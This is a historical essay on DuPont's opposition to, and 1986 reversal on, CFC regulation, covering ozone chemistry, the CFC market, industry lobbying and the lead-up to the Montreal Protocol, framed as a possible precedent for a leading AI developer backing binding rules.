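# DuPont's 1986 reversal on CFC regulation, and what it would take for a leading AI developer to do the same

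## CFCs, the ozone layer and the companies that made them

In September 1986 DuPont, the American chemical company and world's largest maker of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), stopped opposing further limits on them and backed an international agreement to restrict them. Most refrigerators and air conditioners used CFCs as coolants. Chemists had warned since 1974 that they could destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere, where it screens out dangerous ultraviolet light. Governments signed such an agreement, the Montreal Protocol, in September 1987. Six months later DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs, and in 1990 the treaty's members agreed to end production by 2000. DuPont's managers said they had followed the science. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, argue that the company also wanted a new and more profitable market, and they treat its 1986 decision as the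 turning point in the controversy.

The case is relevant to artificial intelligence because a few companies lead that field too, its risks cross borders, and any developer can object that it would lose the market to rivals if it held back alone. It is unclear whether a leading developer's support for binding rules could influence governments and competitors as DuPont's may have.

### What CFCs are and what people used them for

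A CFC is a small molecule that contains only carbon, chlorine and fluorine. NOAA, the US agency for the oceans and the atmosphere, lists CFC-11, CFC-12 and CFC-113 as the principal ones. The numbers encode each molecule's composition, as UNEP, the United Nations Environment Programme, explained in a paper for a 1986 workshop. The last digit is the number of fluorine atoms. The digit before it is the number of hydrogen atoms plus one, and the digit before that is the number of carbon atoms minus one, which is omitted if it is zero. Chlorine fills the remaining bonds, so CFC-12 has one carbon atom, no hydrogen, two fluorines and two chlorines.

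The hydrogen digit matters because compounds with hydrogen partly break down in the lower atmosphere, so less of their chlorine reaches the ozone layer. The compound that the 1980s industry called CFC-22 has one hydrogen atom, and chemists now class it as a hydrochlorofluorocarbon, or HCFC. HCFCs later became one of the two main families of replacements for CFCs.

General Motors' laboratories discovered CFCs in the 1920s, and DuPont sold them for decades under the name Freon. Their appeal was that they did almost nothing. They were non-toxic and non-flammable, so a leaking refrigerator would neither poison a household nor set fire to it, and they were fairly cheap to make. Four uses came to dominate:

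- cooling, in refrigerators, freezers and air conditioners, including those in cars;
- propelling the contents of aerosol cans such as hair sprays and deodorants;
- blowing the bubbles in plastic foam, much of it for insulation;
- cleaning metal parts and circuit boards, mostly with CFC-113.

The mix of uses varied widely by region. In 1984, according to UNEP, aerosols accounted for 53% of CFC-11 and CFC-12 sales inside the European Economic Community (EEC) but only 22% outside it, where the United States and some other countries had restricted CFC aerosols. Refrigeration accounted for 11% inside and 40% outside, and foam for 32% in both. Solvents were a smaller but fast-growing market. The EEC's combined output of CFC-113 and CFC-114 more than doubled between 1976 and 1984.

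A spray can released its CFCs at once, and a refrigerator released them when it leaked or was scrapped. UNEP concluded that virtually all the CFCs ever produced would end up in the air, and in 1986 it found almost no useful technology for capturing them before they escaped. This simplified regulation in one respect, because counting what factories made was nearly as good as measuring what escaped.

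### How CFCs destroy ozone

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms per molecule instead of the usual two. The atmosphere contains very little of it, mostly in the stratosphere, about 15 to 40 kilometres up. Sunlight and chemical reactions constantly make and destroy ozone, and the amount present depends on the balance between the two processes. CFCs upset this balance by speeding up the destruction.

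NOAA's *How do emissions of halogen source gases lead to stratospheric ozone depletion?* explains how CFCs carry chlorine into the stratosphere. CFCs were safe to use in a kitchen because they are inert. For the same reason, they barely react with anything in the lower atmosphere, and they do not dissolve readily in rain, so they accumulate there. In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock found that nearly all the CFCs released up to then were still in the air. Winds mix them around the globe, and slow air movements carry them intact into the stratosphere. Ultraviolet light there is strong enough to break the molecules apart and free the chlorine.

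Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, two chemists at the University of California, Irvine, worked out in 1974 what the chlorine could do next. NOAA's *What are the chlorine and bromine reactions that destroy stratospheric ozone?* gives the basic cycle as two reactions:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

In the first reaction, a chlorine atom takes one oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, leaving ordinary oxygen and chlorine monoxide (ClO). In the second, the chlorine monoxide reacts with a free oxygen atom to form ordinary oxygen and release the chlorine atom. The net effect is that one ozone molecule and one oxygen atom become two molecules of ordinary oxygen. The chlorine is a catalyst because it is unchanged at the end and can repeat the cycle. A single atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules before it reacts with some other gas that ties it up, and many thousands during its total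 time in the stratosphere. The process stops when the air carrying the chlorine sinks back down, which takes several years on average, and rain washes the chlorine out.

A different cycle destroys most of the ozone lost over the poles. The first cycle needs loose oxygen atoms, which are scarce at high latitudes. But in the polar winter the stratosphere gets cold enough for clouds to form, and reactions on the cloud particles produce large amounts of chlorine monoxide. Two chlorine monoxide molecules can join, and when sunlight returns in spring, it splits the pair and frees the chlorine without the need for loose oxygen atoms. Polar ozone can then fall by 2 to 3% a day.

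In 1985, British scientists discovered the Antarctic ozone hole, which CFCs had caused. October ozone over Antarctica had fallen by about 40% since 1957, mostly since the mid-1970s. Scientists had predicted only gradual thinning, and according to an expert assessment that UNEP circulated in 1986, no one had yet established why the drop had occurred. When DuPont changed its position in September 1986, the hole had been observed but its link to CFCs was still in dispute.

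### What ozone loss does, and why waiting makes it worse

A thinner ozone layer lets more ultraviolet light reach the ground, where it causes skin cancer and cataracts and harms plants. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimates that, among people in the United States born between 1890 and 2100, full implementation of the Montreal Protocol will prevent about 63 million cases of cataracts and 443 million of skin cancer, and save about 2.3 million people from dying of skin cancer. These figures come from a model that has to assume what would have happened to the ozone layer without the treaty, but even much lower figures would be very large for one country.

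The main ozone-destroying gases last from about 1 to 100 years in the atmosphere, so the damage in any given year depends on the stock built up over decades, not just on that year's emissions. In projections that UNEP circulated in 1986, ozone fell by less than 3% worldwide over 70 years if emissions of CFC-11 and CFC-12 grew by less than 1.5% a year. If they grew by 3% a year, the loss was 10% and increased rapidly after that. Reported production of the two gases had risen by more than 7% in 1984. According to the same assessment, lost ozone would take tens to hundreds of years to come back.

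That is roughly what has happened. Emissions of ozone-depleting gases peaked in the late 1980s, but the amount over Antarctica kept rising until about 2000. NOAA (2026) reported that this year's Antarctic hole averaged about 25 million square kilometres at the height of the season, the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring. Unusual weather made the hole this large, but only because so much of the old chlorine is still in the stratosphere. With the chlorine levels of 2000, it would have been larger still. On current policies, ozone should return to its 1980 levels by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* (2025).

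### The producers and their customers

Five companies dominated world CFC production, according to a count by the political scientist Robert Falkner cited in Grundmann (2018), *Ozone and climate governance*. They were DuPont and Allied Chemical in the United States, ICI in Britain, Atochem in France and Hoechst in West Germany. Smaller producers operated elsewhere. Twenty-one manufacturers reported their output to the American chemical industry's trade association, and UNEP thought they probably accounted for more than 80% of the world's CFC-11 and CFC-12. In March 1987 a British minister declined to tell Parliament the United Kingdom's share of the European market because the country had only two producers, and either could have used the figure to work out the other's sales (Hansard, 1987).

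DuPont was much larger than the other CFC makers. According to Maxwell and Briscoe, it had more than half of US production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's in the mid-1970s. A decade later, RACHEL's Hazardous Waste News' *DuPont Now Favors Controls on Chemicals Harming Earth's Ozone* (1986) put its share of world output at a similar 20 to 25%. The UNEP (1982) list of reporting companies also includes its subsidiaries in the Netherlands, Argentina, Brazil and Mexico, and a separate DuPont company in Canada. CFCs were a bulk commodity that customers bought largely on price, and DuPont's scale gave it a cost advantage over its rivals.

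DuPont's lead was wider in some products than in others. When the US government later divided up the national allowance for CFC-11, DuPont received 32.1 million kilograms, Allied-Signal (formerly Allied) 22.7 million and Elf Atochem's American subsidiary 21.7 million, with ICI and Hoechst far behind (Code of Federal Regulations, 2014). DuPont's share was about 41% of the total for those five companies. It was the dominant producer but not a monopoly, and sizeable competitors were ready to serve any customer it turned away.

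The customers were far more numerous and scattered. They included makers of refrigerators, cars, foam, cosmetics and electronics, along with everyone who serviced the equipment. Honduras, which made no CFCs, told UNEP that 117 of its industries used them. In 1975 a DuPont spokesman estimated that the industries directly involved with CFCs contributed more than $8 billion a year to the US economy and employed more than 200,000 people. DuPont was fighting regulation at the time and had a strong incentive to define those industries broadly. Still, the CFC business itself was modest compared with the industries that depended on it. The Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry* valued the CFC market at $2.7 billion a year in 1988.

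### Why one country's limits were not enough

A kilogram of CFC-12 does the same harm wherever it is released. A country that cuts its emissions therefore bears the whole cost of the cut but gets only a small part of the benefit, while countries that do nothing get their share for free. This gives each government a reason to let the others go first.

Producers had a commercial version of the same worry, and by the 1980s the American ones had experience to support it. In March 1978 the United States banned CFCs as propellants in most aerosol cans. European governments rejected that approach, and ICI and Atochem kept selling to aerosol makers. Maxwell and Briscoe report an estimate that DuPont and the other US manufacturers lost 20% of the world market because of the ban. A US paper summarised by UNEP blamed the ban for the entire fall in the American share of world production, from over 70%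 in the early 1960s to 34% in 1984. The 20% estimate is more believable, because the ban can't explain a fall measured from some fifteen years before it, over a long period when production was growing in many countries.

For American producers, "losing the market" mainly meant losing their aerosol customers at home, while European producers kept theirs. CFCs were expensive to ship relative to their price, so companies mostly made them near where they sold them. Finished goods were easier to ship, and Cyprus exported 70% of the aerosol cans it filled. Denmark restricted CFC aerosols but exempted those made for export, and the Netherlands exempted exports from its warning labels. Such exemptions let governments act against CFCs at home while protecting their export trade, with little gain to the ozone layer.

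In 1980 the EEC told member states to cut aerosol use by at least 30% from the 1976 level and froze production capacity for CFC-11 and CFC-12. But the frozen capacity was 480,000 tonnes a year, and European plants made 322,000 tonnes in 1984, so they could have raised output by nearly half without breaking the rule. Worldwide, other uses grew as aerosol use fell, so total sales in 1984 were only 7.5% below their 1976 peak.

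Those figures also suggest that if DuPont had simply quit, its competitors could, on paper, have replaced most of its output without building new plants. The companies that reported their output made about 694,000 tonnes of CFC-11 and CFC-12 in 1984. If DuPont's share was 20 to 25%, it made about 140,000 to 175,000 tonnes. Europe alone had about 158,000 tonnes of idle capacity. This estimate is rough, and freight costs would have made replacement harder. DuPont made the general point in its 1986 statement, which said that only cooperation among countries would be effective.

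To cooperate, governments needed to know who was making and using what, but their information was poor. UNEP sent more than 170 requests for data before its 1986 workshop and got 18 replies. The Soviet Union had published no figures since 1975. But a treaty that covered the home countries of five companies would reach most of the world's production, which made it much easier to start regulating CFCs than most global pollutants.

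In March 1985, governments adopted the Vienna Convention, which committed its members to share research and take measures against harm to the ozone layer but set no limits on any chemical. The Montreal Protocol, which they adopted under the convention on 16 September 1987, set binding limits, and every country has since ratified it.

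## DuPont against regulation, 1974 to 1985

DuPont was asking what happened to its fluorocarbons in the air before anyone had linked them to ozone. In 1972 it invited the world's other fluorocarbon makers to a meeting on the subject. It pointed out that nearly a billion pounds (about 450,000 tonnes) of the compounds escaped each year, and said it would be prudent to look for effects on plants and animals. Nineteen companies then formed a research panel, which eventually paid for at least $20 million of work at universities and government laboratories, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018).

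The DuPont chemist Richard Ward recalled in *The Future of Fluorocarbons, Status Report* (1976), a talk to the cosmetics trade, that the first results showed CFCs had no effect on smog. Early in 1974, researchers still expected the chlorine in CFCs to turn into chloride and return harmlessly to the oceans. A few months later, Molina and Rowland proposed that the chlorine would destroy ozone before it reached the oceans.

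### The pledge and the case for waiting

DuPont responded by paying for more research and asking governments to wait for the results. The industry put up more than $1.5 million in 1975 through the chemical makers' trade association, and Ward expected the three-year total to exceed $5 million. DuPont told Congress and the regulators that they could safely put off any decision for two or three years. Its officials also pledged to stop making the suspect chemicals "if credible research demonstrated a significant threat to health or the environment" (quoted in Maxwell and Briscoe).

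DuPont ran a version of the pledge as an advertisement in the New York Times on 30 June 1975. According to the text quoted in *Du Pont*, a hostile Greenpeace pamphlet, the company was "prepared to stop production of the offending compounds" if "reputable evidence" showed that some fluorocarbons caused a health hazard by depleting ozone.

That was a big promise for a manufacturer to make about one of its best-known products, but it was vague. DuPont didn't say how much ozone loss would count as a threat or name an outside body to judge whether the evidence was reputable, so in practice its own managers would decide. Eugene Linden (1993), in *How the world waited too long to rescue the shield*, argues that they demanded very strong evidence. The company consistently challenged Rowland in the 1970s. In 1982 one of its scientists was still arguing in print that CFCs did not last long in the atmosphere,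 though DuPont's scientists later agreed that this question had been largely settled in the 1970s.

Some of the industry's campaign was much rougher. CFC makers bought full-page newspaper advertisements questioning the science, and the trade magazine Aerosol Age suggested that Rowland and Molina were KGB agents. It is hard to tell how much of this was DuPont's doing. Greenpeace says DuPont's chairman called the ozone theory "a load of rubbish" in July 1975, but the quotation is second-hand and fits oddly with how Irving Shapiro, the chairman at the time, dealt with other environmental questions.

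The company's scientific argument is clearer in Ward's talk. New measurements of hydrogen chloride in the stratosphere had not matched the predictions. Chemists had just recognised that another compound, chlorine nitrate, might interrupt the ozone-destroying cycle. The National Academy of Sciences, which advises the US government, had postponed its report to take account of this. Ward said that even if the theory was right, waiting until 1978 would mean losing at most an extra 0.5% of the ozone layer to worldwide CFC use. For American aerosols alone the figure was just over 0.1%, which he compared to moving eight miles closer to the equator. The industry supported a bill that would require regulators to find probable harm before restricting anything.

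The Academy largely agreed with him about how much harm waiting would do. In September 1976 it estimated that releases at the 1973 rate would eventually remove about 7% of the world's ozone, within a range of 2 to 20%, and it thought some regulation would almost certainly be necessary. But a two-year delay would change the loss at any later date by no more than one-sixth of 1%, according to Resources' *Aerosol Sprays Timing the Phaseout*. DuPont's request for a short delay was therefore reasonable on the evidence of 1976.

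But the same calculation supports waiting just as well two years later, and two years after that. In the early 1980s, DuPont was still asking governments to wait for more research. By Linden's count, the world made nearly 19 billion pounds of CFCs (about 8.6 million tonnes) between 1978 and 1988.

DuPont also objected in 1979 that no one had ever detected any ozone depletion. This was true but proved little, because the loss would have been too small to detect even if the theory was right. In 1976 the Academy had estimated the loss to date at about 0.5%, while natural fluctuations could move ozone levels by 5% in either direction.

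### The collapse of the aerosol market

Some of DuPont's customers began abandoning CFCs before the research was finished. In June 1975 Johnson Wax, a large maker of household products, announced at a news conference that it would stop using CFCs in its spray cans. It switched to hydrocarbon propellants and advertised the change, and Gillette and other companies followed. Maxwell and Briscoe estimate that these moves put as much as 25% of DuPont's CFC business at risk. The trade press reported Johnson Wax's decision a week before DuPont published its pledge in the New York Times, so the pledge may have been meant for nervous customers as much as for Congress.

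Legislators in a dozen states introduced bills to regulate CFCs. Oregon banned CFC aerosols, and New York required warning labels. The industry opposed state laws, arguing that only the federal government had the technical staff to assess the science and that any action should follow a national "or even an international approach", as Ward put it.

Meanwhile, sales were already falling before there was any federal rule. According to Resources, world use of CFCs dropped by about 15% between 1974 and 1975, and all of the drop was in the United States, which accounted for about half of world use. This implies that American use fell by about 30% in a single year. A recession may have contributed, but Europe also had a recession without a similar drop.

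Federal agencies acted within weeks, although the Academy had advised that there was no hurry. In October 1976 the Food and Drug Administration proposed a ban on CFCs in hair sprays and deodorants. That December the head of the EPA explained in the agency's *Statement at a Public Meeting on Chlorofluorocarbons* that it had urged pesticide makers to drop CFCs voluntarily and warned that it might otherwise cancel their products' registrations. In 1977 these two agencies and the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) proposed a joint timetable. They estimated that it would affect between a third and a half of the 2.4 billion aerosol containers sold in the country each year. Most of the rest already used other propellants.

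The agencies issued the final rules in March 1978. Manufacturers had to stop making non-essential CFC aerosols by 15 December 1978 and stop shipping them between states by 15 April 1979, according to *Chlorofluorocarbon phaseout begins* (1978), a notice in Chemical & Engineering News. Some medical and insecticide sprays were exempt.

Aerosol use of CFCs had fallen by about 40% before the ban began. EPA's *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15 [1978]* (1978) put releases from aerosols at 511 million pounds in 1973 and about 300 million in 1977. The EPA therefore gave the ban too much credit when it later wrote in the Federal Register (1993) that the ban had cut aerosol use by about 95% and eliminated nearly half of all American CFC consumption. The ban removed most of the remaining use and made it very unlikely that customers would return to CFCs.

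They had not switched to another DuPont fluorocarbon, either. Hydrocarbons were flammable but cheaper than CFCs, and DuPont had no obvious advantage in selling them. A company spokesman complained that the government's schedule "leaves us without a short-term replacement for aerosol products".

### Idle plants and flat prices

DuPont and its American rivals now had factories built for a market that no longer existed. Any producer that raised its prices risked losing customers to a competitor with spare capacity. Maxwell and Briscoe calculated that average US CFC prices, adjusted for inflation, stayed flat for more than a decade.

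The price kept up with inflation, but a half-used plant costs much more than half as much to run as a full one, and DuPont also had to give its large customers substantial discounts. It cut its manufacturing costs, but not by enough to restore the profits. From the late 1970s, the two main products, CFC-11 and CFC-12, earned relatively little. CFC-113, the solvent used on circuit boards, did better.

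European producers had no such problem because they kept their aerosol customers. The EPA had tried to prevent this split by inviting foreign governments to Washington in April 1977 to discuss regulation, but it had little success. According to Andersen and colleagues, European aerosol companies kept denying that alternatives were available, even though the European aerosols on sale in the United States after the ban contained no CFCs. As late as 1987, cosmetic and convenience sprays still accounted for more than a third of the world's use of ozone-depleting chemicals, weighted by their harm to the ozone layer.

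DuPont learned from this that rules confined to the United States put it at a disadvantage. The ban itself probably caused less than the estimated loss of 20% of the world market, since consumers had started leaving before it, but the lesson was the same. When Ward recommended a national or international approach in 1976, he was mainly arguing against laws like Oregon's. After 1978 the company had a commercial reason to want any further rules to apply to everyone.

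However, DuPont did not start asking for international rules. Maxwell and Briscoe report that it also resented the aerosol ban, because it believed regulators had acted on public fears, which activists had distorted, and not on the scientific facts. A company that saw the ban as a mistake was more likely to resist the next rule than to propose a better one, and DuPont resisted further regulation for the next several years.

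### The substitutes programme

DuPont was funding atmospheric research by the early 1970s and began looking for CFC substitutes in the middle of the decade, a search Ward called a "contingency plan". INSEAD's business-school teaching case *DuPont's Choice* (2026) nonetheless discusses why the company did not turn to science and innovation in the early 1970s.

DuPont's chemists concentrated on close relatives of CFCs that contained hydrogen and so did less damage to ozone. They started with CFC-22 and 142b because both were potentially available in quantity and looked safe in toxicity tests, although 142b was flammable. By the middle of 1976 they had made trial versions of all the major kinds of aerosol product with these two chemicals and were testing how well the contents kept. But DuPont was not selling the chemicals for use in aerosols, and Ward told his audience that there was no good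 reason yet to give up CFC-11 and CFC-12. Within three years the American market for CFC aerosols had almost disappeared.

DuPont kept looking for substitutes for the other uses and published its findings in 1980. As it summarised them in 1986, several compounds met its environmental criteria and had the right physical properties for some existing uses of CFCs. CFC-22, which was already sold in large quantities, could replace CFC-12 in more refrigerators and air conditioners, but only if manufacturers redesigned the equipment.

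Maxwell and Briscoe's summary is bleaker: every candidate was either too toxic or too expensive. The two accounts are compatible, because a chemical can work perfectly well in a refrigerator and still find no buyers. Richard Heckert, who later became DuPont's chairman, wrote that "the substitutes could never hope to compete because they were more expensive." As long as CFCs were legal and cheap, customers had no reason to pay more. (How close the substitutes were to being usable by 1986 is still in dispute.)

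Estimates of how much DuPont spent differ widely. Linden's figure is $15 million in the late 1970s, while *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner 2005) gives "some $70 million" for the second half of the decade. Inflation can't explain the gap, since American prices only about doubled between the late 1970s and the late 1980s. One figure may include work that the other leaves out, such as process development or testing, but neither source gives a breakdown. Falkner's figure seems to come from trade magazines of 1988 and 1989, when DuPont was keen to show how seriously it had taken the problem, so it may be too high.

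On either total, DuPont's programme of the 1970s was much smaller than the effort it made once it expected a market for substitutes. Spread over five years, the totals come to $3 million or $14 million a year. DuPont committed more than $30 million to substitutes in 1988 and more than $45 million in 1989.

According to Linden, DuPont all but stopped the work soon after Ronald Reagan won the presidential election of November 1980, because it expected no further regulation. DuPont's own explanation was that neither the market nor regulatory policy had provided the incentives to continue. This is accurate but incomplete, because DuPont was also campaigning against the regulation that would have provided them.

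### Shapiro's approach to government

The campaign seems at odds with the rest of DuPont's politics in those years. Irving Shapiro, a lawyer who became chairman and chief executive in 1974, said the board had wanted "a leadership that understands government". He thought the chemical industry's habit of opposing environmental laws in public did it more harm than good.

In 1976 Shapiro sent Heckert, then a senior vice-president, to work with Congress and the EPA on drafts of the Toxic Substances Control Act. According to Maxwell and Briscoe, the law made companies pay for extensive testing of new chemicals before selling them. Shapiro later called it "a lot better than it would have been" if the industry had simply opposed it to the end. In 1980 DuPont broke with its trade association to support a version of the Superfund law, which made companies pay to clean up abandoned hazardous waste sites.

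Shapiro seems to have bargained when he expected to lose anyway, which explains the contrast with DuPont's conduct on CFCs better than hypocrisy does. His remark about the toxic substances law makes sense only if some such law was likely to pass whatever DuPont did, in which case helping to write it was better than being left out. Both laws also applied to the whole chemical industry, and a company of DuPont's size could afford testing and clean-up more easily than a small one. Restrictions on CFCs, however, would fall on a handful of producers, DuPont above all, and in the early 1980s it had a good chance of preventing them altogether.

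### The Alliance and the "mature" market

Further regulation had seemed a real danger at the start of 1980. In November 1979 the Academy had more than doubled its estimate of eventual ozone loss, to 16.5%. In April 1980 the EPA announced that the United States intended to freeze all CFC production at 1979 levels, according to *Additional Dates of Interest*, a chronology of the dispute. That year the agency proposed extending regulation from aerosols to the other uses of CFCs, with a complete ban as the eventual aim.

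DuPont responded by taking the lead in organising the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, a lobby of CFC makers and their customers. The producers had realised that small firms in every congressional district would impress lawmakers more than a few large chemical companies could. John Chafee, a senator from Rhode Island, told Linden that he remembered "a parade of CFC users coming through" to tell him what he was about to do to their refrigeration businesses.

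Linden calls the Alliance a masterstroke and partly credits it for Congress's loss of interest. Maxwell and Briscoe think DuPont hardly needed it, because the public had stopped worrying about ozone once CFCs were gone from American spray cans. Reagan's election makes it hard to say who is right. Anne Burford, who ran the EPA in the early 1980s, regarded ozone depletion as an unsubstantiated scare story, and many of the staff who knew the subject resigned. The new administration would probably have dropped the EPA's proposals with or without the Alliance. Lobbying is more likely to have mattered in Congress, which could have acted without the EPA.

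In its 1982 and 1983 reports, the Academy put the likely ozone loss at 2 to 4%, far below its 1979 figure. Those who had advised waiting for better science could now feel vindicated. But the 1983 report was reassuring partly because it assumed that CFC production would stay flat, and DuPont and the Alliance set about persuading people that it would. Robert Watson, an influential atmospheric scientist then at NASA, recalled DuPont's representatives arguing at meeting after meeting that the CFC market was "mature". When the atmospheric chemist Ralph Cicerone said in a 1984 talk that the market was growing, a DuPont manager who advised the Alliance on science told him that his figures were scandalously wrong.

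Cicerone was right. In March 1983 a trade publication predicted growth of 4 to 5% a year through 1987, but production grew by about 7% a year. Watson later said of the industry's assurances that "they were stating lies".

Total world production of CFCs stayed below its 1974 peak until 1983, which partly supports DuPont's defence that the market had looked flat if one smoothed the figures for 1980 to 1983. But the decline in aerosols had been hiding growth in other uses, which was bound to show once that decline slowed. Even if DuPont's managers believed what they were saying, few people were in a better position to know that it was wrong, because the company sold to all the industries involved and had helped set up the system through which producers reported their output.

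## What DuPont announced in September 1986

DuPont worked out its new position between June and September 1986. By then British scientists had found the ozone hole, CFC output had climbed back to its old peak, and a lawsuit had left the EPA with a deadline to decide on new rules.

### The ozone hole and the dispute over its cause

In May 1985 three scientists at the British Antarctic Survey published ozone measurements from Halley, an Antarctic research station. By 1984 the spring ozone layer above it was about two-thirds as thick as in earlier decades, according to UKRI's *The story behind the discovery of the ozone hole*. Jonathan Shanklin, one of the three, at first thought the decline was "perhaps peculiar to Antarctica, and only of scientific interest".

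Models of the time typically calculated ozone for a single column of air at 30 degrees north. They predicted little change for at least a decade, and people tended to assume this held for the whole globe. *Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica reveal seasonal ClOx/NOx interaction* (Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin, 1985) argued that the Antarctic measurements showed this assumption was wrong. The circulation of the lower stratosphere did not seem to have changed, so the paper suggested a chemical cause, in which extreme cold made Antarctic ozone unusually sensitive to the growing amount of chlorine. The paper was right about chlorine, although chemists later traced most of the damage to a different set of reactions.

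In 1985, CFCs were one of several proposed causes of the Antarctic ozone hole. American and Japanese scientists soon confirmed the hole in their own records, but its cause was still disputed. Some researchers thought that the air over Antarctica had begun to rise in spring instead of sinking, which would bring up ozone-poor air from below. Others blamed solar activity, which produces nitrogen oxides high in the atmosphere that could sink and destroy ozone.

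Four American teams went to Antarctica in 1986 to study the cause of the ozone hole. In October they told reporters by satellite link that they had strong evidence against two of the theories and suspected a chemical process (The Press, *Scientists seek cause of ozone hole*, 1986). They did not go as far as blaming CFCs (EPA Journal, *Our Fragile Atmosphere*, December 1986). DuPont had issued its statement about four weeks earlier.

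### A new assessment and a growing market

The American industry said a different piece of science had influenced it. Early in 1986, NASA and the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) released an assessment of the ozone layer by about 150 scientists from many countries. It found that CFCs and related gases in the atmosphere had doubled since 1973 and could pose a real threat, according to the physicist Art Hobson, who takes his history from a book by the American diplomat Richard Benedick. No one had yet shown that CFCs had harmed the ozone layer. Benedick (2005), the chief American negotiator of the Montreal Protocol, told the Senate that even the treaty addressed dangers that rested on "scientific theories rather than on proven facts".

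By 1986 CFC use had returned to its level of ten years earlier. DuPont's scientists could see the recovery in the producers' output figures, and Maxwell and Briscoe write that growth of several per cent a year seemed likely to continue indefinitely. Sherwood Rowland wrote in EPA Journal that the air now contained about 3.5 parts per billion of chlorine and was gaining more than one part per billion every decade.

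### The lawsuit and the EPA's deadline

On 27 November 1984 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, sued the EPA for failing to regulate CFCs. *Evaluation of Litigation Risks in Relation to Government Decisions* (Colson and Kennedy, 1987), written by two State Department officials, sets out the legal argument. The Clean Air Act required the head of the EPA to control any substance that he judged likely to affect the ozone layer, if the effects could endanger public health. In October 1980 the agency had written in an official notice that CFC emissions were "a significant and increasing threat to human health and the environment". NRDC argued that with this statement the EPA had made the judgment described in the Act, and so had to regulate CFCs. The EPA held that newer research had made the notice out of date.

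The two sides soon began to negotiate. The Alliance, the CFC industry's lobby, asked to join the case as a defendant so that it could take part, and the court agreed in March 1985. That December the EPA and NRDC settled on a timetable, and a federal judge approved it on 17 May 1986. The EPA had to publish a proposal by 1 May 1987 and a final decision by 1 November. The Alliance neither opposed nor endorsed the dates. Kennedy guessed it did not want to concede that the dates left enough time for a sound decision.

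The order required the EPA to make a decision, but the agency could still conclude that no regulation was necessary. Anyone could challenge that conclusion in court, where judges would look at the evidence the agency had collected. That evidence included an alarming EPA study, which projected 40 million cases of skin cancer and as many as 800,000 deaths over the next 88 years if CFC use kept growing as it was. Courts usually defer to an agency on such questions, but by June 1987 Colson and Kennedy thought a court would overturn a decision not to regulate.

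The Reagan administration had also become less hostile to the subject. In September 1985 the president asked the Senate to approve the Vienna Convention, which he described as a foundation for global action (Reagan Library, *Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer*, 1985). Lee Thomas, the new head of the EPA, said that society could no longer risk experimenting with the atmosphere. He planned to settle the treaty and any domestic rules together, which he called a "coupled decision".

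### The demands for deep cuts

In the spring of 1986 environmental groups called for immediate reductions in CFC production. David Doniger of NRDC warned that delay would lead to an emergency that would "make Chernobyl look like a trash fire at the county dump". EPA officials said publicly that only an immediate cut of 85% would stop chlorine from building up.

That figure is so high because CFCs last so long. The amount of a CFC in the air changes each year by

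emissions − (amount in the air ÷ average lifetime)

If an 85% cut is needed to hold the amount of CFCs in the atmosphere steady, natural processes must be removing only about 15% as much as factories and leaking equipment add. With emissions frozen at the 1986 level, the amount would keep rising until removal caught up, at nearly seven times its starting point (1 ÷ 0.15). That would take centuries, but the amount would double in the first twenty years if CFCs last about 100 years on average. This estimate is rough because it treats all CFCs as one gas, but it shows that a freeze would have fallen far short of solving the problem.

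Analysts reached similar conclusions in more detail at a UNEP workshop in Leesburg, Virginia, from 8 to 12 September 1986. UNEP's *Report of the Second Part of the Workshop* (1986) summarises their papers. Irving Mintzer of the World Resources Institute, a research group in Washington, modelled limits on total production and on particular uses, and found neither adequate. Another model projected an ozone loss of 4% by 2100 under a cap on production capacity, and 3% if governments also banned CFC aerosols. John Hoffman of the EPA calculated that holding the loss to 1 or 2% at 50 degrees of latitude would require emissions below their 1980 level. The EPA estimated that each 1% loss would cause 20,000 more skin cancers a year in the United States.

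The case for a slower approach was also discussed. James Hammitt of the Rand Corporation found that waiting was cheaper than early controls only if ozone depletion was unlikely. A speaker for the European aerosol trade wanted scientists to set a maximum safe limit first, but others pointed out how hard that would be.

Doniger and his colleague David Wirth addressed the companies directly in a paper called "Preparing for a CFC Phaseout: Who Will Be Left In The Cold?" They argued that customers had the most to lose from a sudden limit, and that investing in substitutes now would protect both them and the producers. In the discussion that followed, participants noted that higher CFC prices could help bring alternatives to market. Two weeks later, DuPont made much the same point about incentives.

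### DuPont's internal review

In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mack McFarland, began to re-examine the evidence. Steed was a chemical physicist and the environmental manager of the Freon division, and McFarland was an atmospheric scientist the company had hired in the early 1980s. Maxwell and Briscoe, who had help from DuPont officials, give the only detailed account of the two scientists' work.

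Steed and McFarland used models and assumptions similar to those in the WMO assessment, and ran them with CFC production increasing. Ozone fell significantly in almost every scenario. They concluded that the world should hold CFC production at its existing level, and senior management agreed.

Steed and McFarland reached their conclusion by replacing the assumption of a flat market that DuPont had been defending with growth that matched the company's own sales. The conclusion required no new chemistry and did not depend on the ozone hole, which models of this kind had failed to predict and could not yet reproduce.

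Steed was also thinking about politics. He and Kevin Fay, the director of the Alliance, believed strict domestic regulation would come unless the industry acted decisively to prevent it.

### The Alliance's announcement

DuPont worked with its customers through the Alliance to win their support, and waited for the Alliance to announce a new policy before revealing its own, according to Maxwell and Briscoe. The Alliance announced its policy in September 1986, on behalf of about 500 companies.

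Richard Barnett, the Alliance's chairman and an executive at a large maker of air conditioners, explained the policy in EPA Journal that December. The Alliance still saw no actual risk from current CFC use. But in all the computer models, large future growth in CFC use might significantly deplete ozone in the second half of the 21st century, and Barnett wrote that such growth "would be unacceptable to future generations". He also cited concern over the unexplained ozone losses in Antarctica. The Alliance had asked in 1980 for at least three to five years of further research, and Barnett called the WMO assessment an important event in the Alliance's re-evaluation.

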